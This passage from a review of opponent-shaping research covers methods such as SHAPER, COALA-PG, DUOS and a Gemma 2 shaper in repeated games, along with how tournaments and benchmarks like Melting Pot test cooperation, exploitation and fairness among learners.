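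| SHAPER | All rounds so far | All matches in the lifetime | −0.1 | −2.8 |

In this comparison, the methods with more memory also exploited their partners more. A fixed policy can train a partner to cooperate, but it can't change once the partner has learned, which limits how much it can exploit the partner. In Matching Pennies, the Good Shepherd earned 0 because the partner can learn a safe reply to any fixed policy, while SHAPER earned 0.9 out of a possible 1.

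The researchers tested the value of context with a partner that stopped learning after two matches. The best response to such a partner is to stop teaching it and exploit its fixed policy. SHAPER averaged −0.8, while a version that forgot everything between matches didn't adapt and averaged −1.25.

Shaping had a different result in a larger game called "IPD in the Matrix". Two players walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, and when they meet, the mix of coins each one holds sets its chance of cooperating. Two naive learners trained together scored 5.56 each. SHAPER scored 22.44 with a naive learner, which scored 21.49. Both did about four times as well as the naive pair, and their scores were nearly equal. SHAPER achieved this partly by collecting most of the coins early on, especially the Defect coins, which left its partner with little except Cooperate coins. This limited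 what the partner could do, whereas tit-for-tat influences a partner by making defection unprofitable.

A high score isn't always a sign of shaping. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that an experienced player could collect every coin before a beginner reached any, so the beginner never learned. The Good Shepherd also did about as well there as SHAPER, despite having no memory. A player can often tell from the board what has just happened. For example, if both players and a coin are on one square, one of the players has almost certainly gone for the other's coin. The researchers recommend checking that a new partner can still learn against a trained player.

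### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Two M-FOS learners cooperated with each other, even though the best policy against a naive learner is to exploit it. Lu and colleagues obtained this result by changing the partners during training. M-FOS played only naive learners at first, and the researchers then slowly replaced them all with other M-FOS learners. Each learner was still trained to raise only its own payoff, and they ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat.

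*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order works. Extortion succeeds only if the partner gains by cooperating more. The extortioner in the worked example, for instance, reciprocates just enough to make this true. When two extortioners meet, each faces a policy that rewards it for cooperating more, so learning moves both towards cooperation.

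The researchers then trained whole groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Groups that contained both naive learners and learners that played the meta-game reached cooperation, even if the meta-game players started out always defecting. Groups without naive learners stayed in mutual defection. A player that optimises over a lifetime doesn't update during that lifetime, so if everyone does this, nobody can observe a partner learning or discover that reciprocating would make a partner more cooperative later. Naive partners provide that evidence, which leads meta-game players from defection to extortion. Playing against other extortioners then leads them from extortion to cooperation.

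The same explanation applies to LOLA. When a LOLA learner predicts only a few steps, its model of the partner stays close to the actual partner, which is also an extortioner, and the two learn to cooperate. When both predict 20 steps, they keep trying to extort each other and earn little.

#### COALA-PG

Those group experiments used exact payoffs, which a program can calculate only for simple games. To train players from sampled games, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. Like SHAPER, it trains one recurrent network whose memory persists across all the matches in a lifetime. It also accounts for learners updating from many matches at once, as they do in practice.

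Suppose the partner learns from 100 matches played in parallel. One defection changes the partner's next update by only about a hundredth as much as it would with a single match. But the update then affects all 100 of the next matches, so the total effect is just as large. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with later payoffs from all the parallel matches. The M-FOS training rule gives too much weight to the current match, where defecting earns a higher payoff. When the researchers trained the same network with the M-FOS rule in a mixed group, the whole group ended up defecting. Players trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, although they had to work out which kind of partner they had from its play.

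The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets polluted. Cleaning the river takes time away from picking, so each player earns more if the other does it. Either player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. COALA-PG players got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning, though those learners still earned more than they did with players trained by the rival methods. When COALA-PG players trained in a mixed group, they shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less.

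The cooperative result in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs further confirmation. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG, which has no released code. They reproduced its exploitation of naive learners but couldn't reproduce its cooperation in mixed groups.

### Inferring what kind of partner it is

The naive learners in these groups are partners that adapt and can therefore be shaped. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way to do without them in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. A network with a memory can adapt during a match while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. A player that learns to adapt this way can replace the naive learner.

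The researchers trained such networks in 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Half the games were against another learning network, and half were against a fixed player with five randomly chosen probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible pairs of moves. They did not tell the network which kind of partner it had. Over ten runs, networks that learned by either of two algorithms came to cooperate with each other.

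Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained a network only against the random fixed players. It learned to identify a partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 a round with one training algorithm and 1.25 with the other. Mutual cooperation pays 1 in this version of the game.
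3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, as the networks updated, from one game to the next.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Without the random fixed players, the networks didn't need to learn to adapt, and they ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when the researchers gave them their partner's identity at the start. A network with this information doesn't need to work out a reply during the game, so its partner has nothing to influence.

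The third step was less reliable with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into defection. The researchers designed the other algorithm, which trains a network to predict how games will continue and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which also adapt in context and train on very diverse data, but their evidence comes from small networks playing one game.

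### DUOS: a trained rule for updating a policy

In SHAPER and COALA-PG, one network both plays the game and adapts to the partner. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which separates the two tasks. A policy plays the game, and a second network changes that policy after each match. The second network replaces a hand-written update rule such as LOLA's.

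In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, for the same five situations as in the fixed players above. After a match of 20 rounds, DUOS updates it as follows:

1. For each situation, the program works out how often it came up, how often the partner cooperated in it, how likely DUOS itself was to cooperate, and what DUOS earned there on average.
2. The update network reads these figures, along with DUOS's average payoff for the match and its own payoff table. It also has a memory of earlier matches.
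3. The network outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating for each situation. If the current probability is 50%, a change of +1 raises it to 73% and a change of −1 lowers it to 27%.
4. The program adjusts the policy to fit these changes, and the next match begins.

DUOS has no access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The update network stays fixed after training. Each new lifetime starts from a random policy, so whatever the policy becomes is due to the update network.

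#### Objective and training partners

Lee and colleagues trained the update network over lifetimes of 100 matches. Let A(h) be the average payoff of all the policies from the start of the lifetime up to the one after h updates. The objective is

[A(10) + A(25) + A(50) + A(100)]/4.

Early policies count towards all four averages, but late ones count only towards the last. A policy from the first ten updates therefore has about 16 times the weight of one from the last fifty, which favours rules that learn quickly. M-FOS instead adds up the payoffs of all the matches.

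To find better rules, the program adds random noise to the network's changes and runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies. It then makes a change more likely if the payoffs that followed it were higher than the average in the other three lifetimes. This avoids calculating gradients through the partner's learning, a calculation that can become extremely unstable over many updates. Because the program uses both players' policies to calculate exact payoffs during training, a developer needs simulated partners to train DUOS, although DUOS can later play with strangers.

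In the first stage, 40% of DUOS's training was self-play, 40% was with naive learners, 10% was with a partner that almost always cooperated, and 10% was with one that almost always defected. The researchers then added six rounds of training against exploiters. In each round, they froze DUOS, trained a new partner to earn as much as possible against it, and continued training DUOS with a mix of partners that included these exploiters.

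#### Exploiting a naive learner

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS over lifetimes of 50 matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At the start, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, which is less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. DUOS exploited the naive learner, so the naive learner's high rate of cooperation would be a misleading measure of success on its own.

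The researchers also repeated these lifetimes with DUOS playing its final policy, unchanged, from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy alone isn't enough to make a partner cooperate. DUOS first has to make cooperation rewarding for the partner and can exploit it only afterwards, as in the worked example.

#### Cooperating with copies

When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end of the lifetime. They averaged 2.93 each, close to the 3 that full cooperation pays. Pairs of DUOS players from separate training runs behaved similarly, so this doesn't depend on playing an exact copy. The rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma carried over to two other games without retraining. Copies averaged 2.92 in Chicken, where full cooperation pays 3, and 3.79 in the Stag Hunt, where it pays 4.

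These figures are weaker evidence about self-interested learning than they seem, because when DUOS trained with a copy of itself, the program credited each copy with the average of both players' payoffs. Averaging has the same effect as adding the partner's payoff to the learner's own, the remedy described in the first section. It makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other copy does, so it removes the dilemma from this part of the training.

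A developer has good reason to do this, because a change to the rule changes how both copies play, and someone who deploys many copies cares about their average payoff. But the result can't show that learners trained only on their own payoffs would have found cooperation. M-FOS provides better evidence of that, since each learner was trained on its own payoff, although, unlike DUOS, it had access to its partner's policy.

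DUOS didn't learn to shape partners in the Coin Game. That game has too many situations for the update network to change the policy separately in each, so Lee and colleagues only let the network shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step, depending on which coin each player had taken last. After training, the network left the step almost unchanged, and DUOS learned much as a naive learner would.

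### Language models as players

A large language model can play a repeated game from a description of the rules, without training on the game. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that defected at different rates. All three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person. But Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its partner always cooperated.

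These models are old, and newer ones may play differently. In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 usually cooperated, and it played in much the same way whether or not people could chat with it. The researchers used one model with one fixed set of instructions, and they caution that other models or instructions could lead to different behaviour.

Predicting a partner's move and acting sensibly on the prediction are separate skills. The survey describes social chain-of-thought, in which the model predicts its partner's next move before choosing its own. The method is meant to help in games such as Bach or Stravinsky, where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

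None of these models was updating its weights to earn more points. Any cooperation reflects their earlier training and instructions, so it can't show whether learning from one's own payoffs leads to cooperation.

#### Training a language model to shape another

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open language model with about 2 billion parameters, on payoffs. Each copy read a description of the game and the last pair of moves, then gave its action as a single word or letter. One copy was a naive learner that updated by PPO after every match of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five matches, using its total payoff over all of them.

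The method, called ShapeLLM, gives the shaper context as text. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of how often each pair of moves has occurred since the first match, so the shaper can track changes in the partner's behaviour without a full record.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
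| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with changed payoffs for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while so that the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. It did about as well against partners that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though it had to cooperate for longer with the less cooperative ones. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current match didn't achieve this effect, so the extra information alone can't explain it.

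In the Stag Hunt, the shaper led its partner to the best outcome for both, while 90% of the pairs without a shaper settled on the safe but worse outcome. The shaper and its partner cooperated even though both were self-interested, but cooperation is easier in this game because a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner.

Every run in the last row of the table ended in mutual cooperation, but the researchers had raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome. The partner kept its ordinary payoffs, so it still had a reason to defect. This shows that a shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation can teach a self-interested learner to cooperate. It doesn't show that a self-interested shaper would aim for mutual cooperation, and the one in the first row didn't. The shaper's 5.88 includes the added reward, so it isn't comparable with the 3.96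 above.

The researchers considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs instead. This changed the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. A learner with a combined reward has the same weakness against a partner that always defects.

All these results come from one small model, which could choose only between fixed actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape, and what would happen if the players could also talk.

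### Whose payoff did the training raise?

Moves alone don't reveal which payoff each learner was trained to raise, so a reader should check this before describing a result as cooperation among self-interested learners. Two DUOS copies end up cooperating in almost every round, and so do two M-FOS learners, but their training rewarded different things.

| Cooperative result | Payoff used in training | Training partners |
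|---|---|---|
| Two M-FOS learners | Each learner's own | Naive learners, then more and more M-FOS learners |
| COALA-PG in mixed groups | Each learner's own | Naive learners and other COALA-PG players |
| Networks that infer their partner | Each learner's own | Random fixed players and other networks |
| Two copies of DUOS | The average of both in self-play, otherwise its own | Copies, naive learners, fixed players and exploiters |
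| ShapeLLM in the Stag Hunt | Each learner's own | One naive learner |
| ShapeLLM in the changed Prisoner's Dilemma | The shaper's own, with a higher value for mutual cooperation | One naive learner |

In the first three rows, every learner pursued its own payoff, but cooperation also depended on the mix of training partners the researchers had chosen. COALA-PG players defected when their group had no naive learners, and so did the networks that never met random fixed players. A developer can choose its own learner's training partners but can't control how other developers train theirs. A learner that has only learned to exploit naive learners may not respond to extortion by cooperating more.

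## Testing a cooperative learner

Researchers entered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Each strategy played the others, and the one with the highest total score won. As Lee and colleagues point out, tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent. It defects only in retaliation, so it can never get ahead of an opponent. Such a strategy can still come first if it scores well against most opponents while the strategies that outscore it do badly against one another.

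In an example from Lee and colleagues, a player who beats its partner by 2.10 to 1.30 a round earns less than players who cooperate and get 3.0 each. A tester should therefore judge a self-interested learner by its own average payoff, not by how many partners it beats.

Before measuring the learner's average performance, the tester has to choose the games, the partners, the number of rounds, and what each player may observe. Afterwards, the tester should look for partners that make the learner fail, because an average over ordinary partners can hide these failures.

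### Games, partners and length

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in every type of game with two players, two actions each and no ties in either player's ranking of the outcomes. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the names of either player's actions doesn't change the game, so these pairs include each game four times. That leaves 144 types, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

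The entrants included variants of tit-for-tat, reinforcement learners, expert algorithms, strategies produced by simulated evolution and a player that moved at random. They played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six measures:

- the average payoff over all games and partners;
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any of the other 24 did;
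- the algorithm's lowest relative score, which shows how badly it can do;
- how common the algorithm became in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread for 10,000 generations;
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures.

The table gives ranks for four of the algorithms. Each cell lists the rank after 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the last column averages all 18 ranks.

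| Algorithm | Average payoff | Worst case | Simulated population | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 7, 3, 2 | 4.8 |
| M-Qubed | 14, 20, 4 | 15, 19, 5 | 17, 19, 5 | 13.2 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat (Godfather) | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 | 8, 8, 22 | 15.3 |

S++ never ranked below second on any measure at any game length. Bully, which always holds out for the deal with the highest payoff for itself, tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games, but its worst-case rank fell from 7th to 20th. Given enough time, most partners probably accept this deal, but Bully never tries anything else with those that don't. Bully might be a reasonable choice for a designer who knows that the partners will adapt, but it would otherwise be a large risk.

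An algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on the length of the game. M-Qubed learns slowly, so it ranked 20th on average payoff after 1,000 rounds but 4th after 50,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 rounds would reject it, while one who ran only the longest games might recommend it for use with a partner who leaves after 100 rounds. Generalised tit-for-tat fell from 11th to 22nd because it doesn't adapt while its competitors keep learning. Crandall and colleagues note that it does well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in the other games, so testing it only on the Prisoner's Dilemma would have overstated its performance.

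In this comparison, the way S++ chooses among its experts also seems to have contributed at least as much to its success as the experts themselves. A version labelled "simple", apparently with a plainer list of experts, had a mean rank of 6.1. EEE and Exp3, which chose from the full list by other rules, had mean ranks of 9.1 and 17.2.

Ranks don't show how much better one algorithm performed than another, and they depend on which other algorithms take part. Adding ten more stubborn players would probably have lowered Bully's average. None of the 25 algorithms was an opponent-shaping method such as LOLA. Crandall had also designed S++, so this was partly a test of his own algorithm, although the wide range of games and measures left less room to favour it.

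### Copies and strangers

Self-play is an easy test to pass. Two copies of a program that always cooperates earn 3 each per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as do two copies of tit-for-tat. The two programs get the same score, even though a defector would average 5 per round against the one that always cooperates and barely more than 1 against tit-for-tat. Copies that trained together may also share habits that other programs lack, such as who goes first when they take turns.

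Pairing copies from separate training runs tests whether they can cooperate without relying on habits that arose by chance in one run. DUOS passed this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But such copies still share a designer, a training method and a set of training partners, so the test doesn't show that a learner can cooperate with a player developed elsewhere.

To test how well a learner cooperates with strangers, the tester needs partners that the developer has never seen. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests built on this idea. Developers may train their players in a game for as long as they like, but the testers hold back the players they will meet in the test, called the background population. The main score is the average payoff of the players under test. In "resident" scenarios,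 these players are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits.

Some of the first results show that self-play can hide a learner's weakness with unseen partners. In the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, learners trained to raise the group's average payoff scored about as well in self-play as learners trained on their own payoffs. With unseen partners, the first group's scores were closer to those of random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these players had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

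Training learners on the group's payoff sometimes works. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, only learners trained this way did significantly better than random. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and these learners also did best in its versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

Leibo and colleagues also tested groups in which every player was a copy of one trained policy. In ordinary group self-play, several policies train together and can specialise. In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of learner did well with its training group and with policies it had not trained with, but badly with copies of itself. Some of its policies had learned one part of the job and relied on other players to do the rest.

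#### Ten partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *Melting Pot 2.0* has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players choose their moves by collecting tokens, as in "IPD in the Matrix". Trained players usually meet more than 50 times in one game. The table groups the test's ten scenarios by the partner's behaviour.

| Partner | A reply that does well |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect |
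| Always defects | Always defect |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then defects for ever | Always cooperate |
| Does the same after the second defection | Cooperate; in principle, one defection is safe |
| Plays tit-for-tat, with or without occasional random defections | Cooperate and forgive |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Cooperate at first, then retaliate |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat, with or without random defections | Defect until the partner gives in, then cooperate |

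One scenario also includes both partners that always cooperate and partners that always defect. The player doesn't know in advance which partner it has, and finding out can lose it points. Suppose it defects in the first of 50 meetings. If the partner always cooperates, the player can go on defecting and earn 250 points, 100 more than by cooperating throughout. If the partner responds to one defection by defecting forever, the player earns 5 + 49 × 1 = 54 points, 96 fewer than by cooperating throughout. When these are the only two possibilities, defecting first raises the player's expected score only if the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 49%. A player's average score in this test therefore depends partly on how often the testers use each partner.

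The rules don't allow further training during the test, so a player can adapt only through its memory of the current game. This suits networks with memory better than algorithms such as M-Qubed, which do all their learning while they play.

#### Contests with unseen partners

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 competition. In the final round, 23 teams entered players for four games, and the organisers tested them in 51 scenarios with 80 runs each. Eight teams scored higher than the best of the standard algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues had tested. The successful entries included hand-written rules as well as trained networks, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a team found a better way of learning. Twelve of the 51 scenarios were also a weaker test, because teams had received scores on them during a practice phase and could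 adjust their entries.

A later contest tested agents based on large language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes its five text-based settings, which include haggling, choosing a pub and organising collective action by workers. In the final evaluation, agents played with background players that the organisers had held back and with agents from the five best submissions, so contestants supplied some of the partners, as in Axelrod's tournaments. But the organisers designed most scenarios to encourage cooperation and filled them with mostly cooperative partners, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would deal with a partner who wants to exploit it.

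### What each player may observe

The tester also has to decide what information the players get. If one player can read its partner's policy and another can see only its partner's moves, a difference in their scores may come from the information rather than the learning method.

Lee and colleagues faced this problem in the tournament they ran for DUOS in 2026. The tournament covered the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In the first four games, each pairing of trained players ran for 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, of 20 rounds each. The table shows what the main entrants could use in those four games.

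| Entrant | Partner's policy | Partner's payoffs | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | No | No | Its own payoff table and the last match |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | No | No | Everything it has seen in the lifetime |
| M-FOS, naive learner | Given after each match | No | Its own policy |
| Reciprocator | Given after each match | Yes | 2,048 practice matches before each update |
| LOLA, POLA | Estimated from moves | Yes | An assumption that the partner is a naive learner |

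DUOS had less information than most of its competitors, which makes a high score more impressive. But it had trained with many kinds of partner, whereas SHAPER and the version of M-FOS in the tournament had trained only with naive learners. A different version of M-FOS had learned to cooperate with another M-FOS learner. The tournament therefore compared training partners as well as learning methods, and it can't show how well M-FOS or SHAPER would do if trained with the same partners as DUOS.

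#### Rebuilding the competitors

A tournament is also unfair if the organisers run a faulty implementation of someone else's method. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce a published result for each method where they could, and wrote down nearly all the criteria for success beforehand.

Advantage Alignment failed in all six of its training runs. LOQA passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Lee and colleagues excluded both, so DUOS was never tested against two of the newer shaping methods. The failures don't prove that the methods don't work. Advantage Alignment had no released code for this experiment and its paper didn't state the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to guess part of the set-up.

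Other checks had mixed results. Reciprocator failed all eight runs with the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its released code, so the researchers entered the released code. SHAPER earned 2.97 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly below the pass mark of 3.15, and they entered it with a warning. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than its paper had reported. The researchers entered COALA-PG only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a version trained purely to shape naive learners. It finished last, but that result doesn't show how well the cooperative version would do.

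S++ wasn't among the entrants either. The 50 matches of 20 rounds add up to 1,000 rounds, a length at which S++ had come first on every measure in the earlier comparison. S++ would have needed both players' payoffs, but LOLA and POLA received those too. Neither comparison shows how S++ and the shaping methods would do against each other.

### Reading the scores

Lee and colleagues scored each entrant by its average payoff per round (per step in the Coin Game), weighting all partners equally and excluding self-play. The table shows DUOS's results in each game.

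| Game | Entrants | DUOS's rank | DUOS's score | Highest score | Partners DUOS outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 1 | 2.18 | 2.18 (DUOS) | 2 of 8 |
| Matching Pennies | 7 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 (SHAPER) | 6 of 6 |
| Chicken | 7 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.56 (Reciprocator) | 2 of 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 7 | 5 | 3.42 | 3.67 (M-FOS) | 6 of 6 |
| Coin Game | 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 (SHAPER) | 2 of 4 |

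As in Axelrod's tournaments, outscoring more partners did not always mean earning more points in total. DUOS won the Prisoner's Dilemma although six of its eight partners outscored it. In the Stag Hunt, it outscored every partner but came fifth. A player can get ahead in the Stag Hunt only by defecting while its partner cooperates. It then earns 3 points and its partner earns 0, but both would have earned 4 by cooperating.

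DUOS came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma without cooperating much with strangers. Its largest payoff, 3.96, came from exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, its average falls to 1.93 and its lead over LOLA, at 1.83, shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10. Both players averaged more than 2.4 in only three pairings of different methods: LOLA with the naive learner, with Reciprocator and with DUOS. Someone looking for a partner that strangers can cooperate with might therefore prefer LOLA, despite its lower overall score.

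For this reason, a tester should also record what the partner earns. Melting Pot also measures the background players' average payoff and how equal their payoffs are. The rate of mutual cooperation is useful too, but it can't replace payoffs. In the last of Crandall and colleagues' studies with people, it had a correlation of 0.91 with players' payoffs.

#### How SHAPER and M-FOS did in Chicken

In Chicken, SHAPER placed fifth with an average of 1.35, and M-FOS placed last with 1.34. Both earned about 3.9 of a possible 4 against the naive learner, because it learned to yield. But when they met each other, neither yielded, and SHAPER averaged 0.26 and M-FOS 0.06. They also had the two lowest self-play scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that training only with naive learners taught SHAPER and M-FOS mainly to exploit.

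DUOS didn't yield to M-FOS or SHAPER either. It played Chicken with the update rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and averaged 0.11 a round with M-FOS and 0.07 with SHAPER, although yielding would have earned it 1. The researchers also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken itself, and entered it in the same tournament without SHAPER. This version yielded to M-FOS and averaged 0.98 a round with it. DUOS's overall score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third, because M-FOS and POLA gained even more from its yielding. A self-interested player should still prefer this version, because its own score is higher.

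#### When a common scale misleads

To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues put each score on a scale from 0 for the lowest entrant to 1 for the highest. Only four methods played all five games. Of these, DUOS had the highest average at 0.82, followed by SHAPER at 0.71, M-FOS at 0.61 and the naive learner at 0.39.

Such a scale is sensitive to the choice of entrants. After calculating the first scores, Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the entrants in Chicken. The naive learner's average payoff then fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its score on the common scale rose from 0.20 to 0.87 because the other entrants' payoffs had fallen further. DUOS dropped from first place to third. The researchers published the results both with and without SHAPER, but they were testing their own method and had chosen the games, entrants and scoring themselves.

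Agapiou and colleagues describe a similar problem in Melting Pot's version of Coins. Random play does extremely badly there, so any player that avoids the worst mistakes looks good by comparison. If random play scored −100, mutual defection 0 and the best entrant 5, a player that always defects would get 100/105, or 95% of the top mark. All the algorithms they tested scored highly in Coins, but when the researchers watched the players, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

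### Partners trained to break the learner

To find weaknesses that ordinary partners don't look for, a tester can train exploiters, agents that learn to take advantage of the learner, against a frozen copy of its method. Lee and colleagues did this while training DUOS. The method is frozen, but the learner still adapts during the game as usual, so an exploiter can also discover how to manipulate its learning.

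Lee and colleagues gave their exploiters an advantage by letting them see DUOS's current policy before each match. They then measured

exploitability = exploiter's average payoff against DUOS − a reference strategy's average payoff against DUOS.

The reference strategy is tit-for-tat, except in Matching Pennies, where it is choosing heads half the time. An exploitability of zero means that the exploiter did no better than the reference. The researchers trained a fresh exploiter and tested it on 1,024 new lifetimes, so DUOS couldn't do well just because it had met that exploiter in training.

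They used the measure to test whether the six rounds of training against exploiters had made DUOS more robust. In Matching Pennies, a purely competitive game, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and it fell in all ten comparisons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability started lower and fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, with a margin of error that included no improvement. The extra training didn't clearly raise DUOS's tournament score there either. The evidence that this training protects a learner in mixed-motive games is therefore weak.

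A low figure may also mean that the search for a weakness wasn't good enough. Agapiou and colleagues trained exploiters for every Melting Pot scenario to estimate the highest score a player could reach, and some did no better than random play. This happened to their usual learning algorithm in five scenarios of a repeated version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, but a different algorithm trained on the same game did very well. A tester can therefore take a successful exploiter as proof of a weakness but can't conclude from a failed one that there is none, especially after trying only one training method.

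Lower exploitability is also not always better for the learner. In Chicken, the version of DUOS that refused to yield had an exploitability of 0.02, and the version trained on Chicken had 0.89. The second version yields to a partner who won't, which makes it easy to exploit but also let it earn nine times as much as the first against M-FOS. In mixed-motive games, an exploiter can gain without the learner losing, so the tester needs to report how much the learner earns against the exploiter and compare that with what it could have earned by standing firm.

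## Failures that remain when each learner works as designed

Two learners can each cooperate with copies of themselves and punish anyone who exploits them, yet still end up fighting each other because they aim for different fair outcomes. This problem does not appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt because these games are symmetric, giving both players the same options and payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains that every impartial standard of fairness recommends the same outcome in a symmetric game, provided the players can randomise together. In asymmetric games, the standards can recommend different outcomes.

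### Two fair outcomes and one fight

Stastny and colleagues use an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players score only if they choose the same action.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a formula that scores every pair of payoffs, and different welfare functions select different outcomes in this game. One that favours equal payoffs selects always playing S, and one that maximises the total payoff selects always playing B. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what each can guarantee itself. By randomising, the first player can guarantee itself 4/3 and the second 2/3. Playing B half the time and S half the time gives them averages of 3 and 1.5, so their gains are 5/3 and 5/6 and the product is about 1.39, compared with 0.89 for always playing S or always playing B.

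Suppose the first player's learner aims for the bargaining solution by alternating between B and S, while the second player's learner insists on equal payoffs and always plays S. They match in every other round and average 1 each. By each learner's standard of fairness, the other is breaking the plan. If both punish any departure, as Godfather does, each tries to hold the other to its maximin value, and they average 4/3 and 2/3 while the punishment lasts. Both would earn more if they followed the same standard, whichever of the two it was. Ending the punishment helps only briefly, because the first learner soon plays B again.

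To test for such failures, Stastny and colleagues paired learners from separate training runs. Some used LOLA, and others used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's method that can aim for any chosen welfare function. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, these learners typically cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the uneven games, learners that aimed for the same welfare function did slightly worse together than with their training partners, and those that aimed for different ones did much worse. LOLA has no stated welfare function, but different LOLA pairs had settled on different outcomes, so players from different pairs often failed to coordinate.

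The learners based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's method didn't treat a mismatch in Bach or Stravinsky as defection, but they did punish each other in an uneven version of Coins. There, the players maximise their total payoff by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefits one of them more. A learner that aims for equal payoffs lets the other player make up the difference by sometimes taking a coin alone. A learner that maximises the total can mistake this for defection.

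Stastny and colleagues propose learners that each accept a list of welfare functions. If the partner's moves fit another function on the list, the learner picks again from the list instead of punishing. It punishes only moves that fit none of them. In their tests, coordination failed only when the two players' lists had no function in common.

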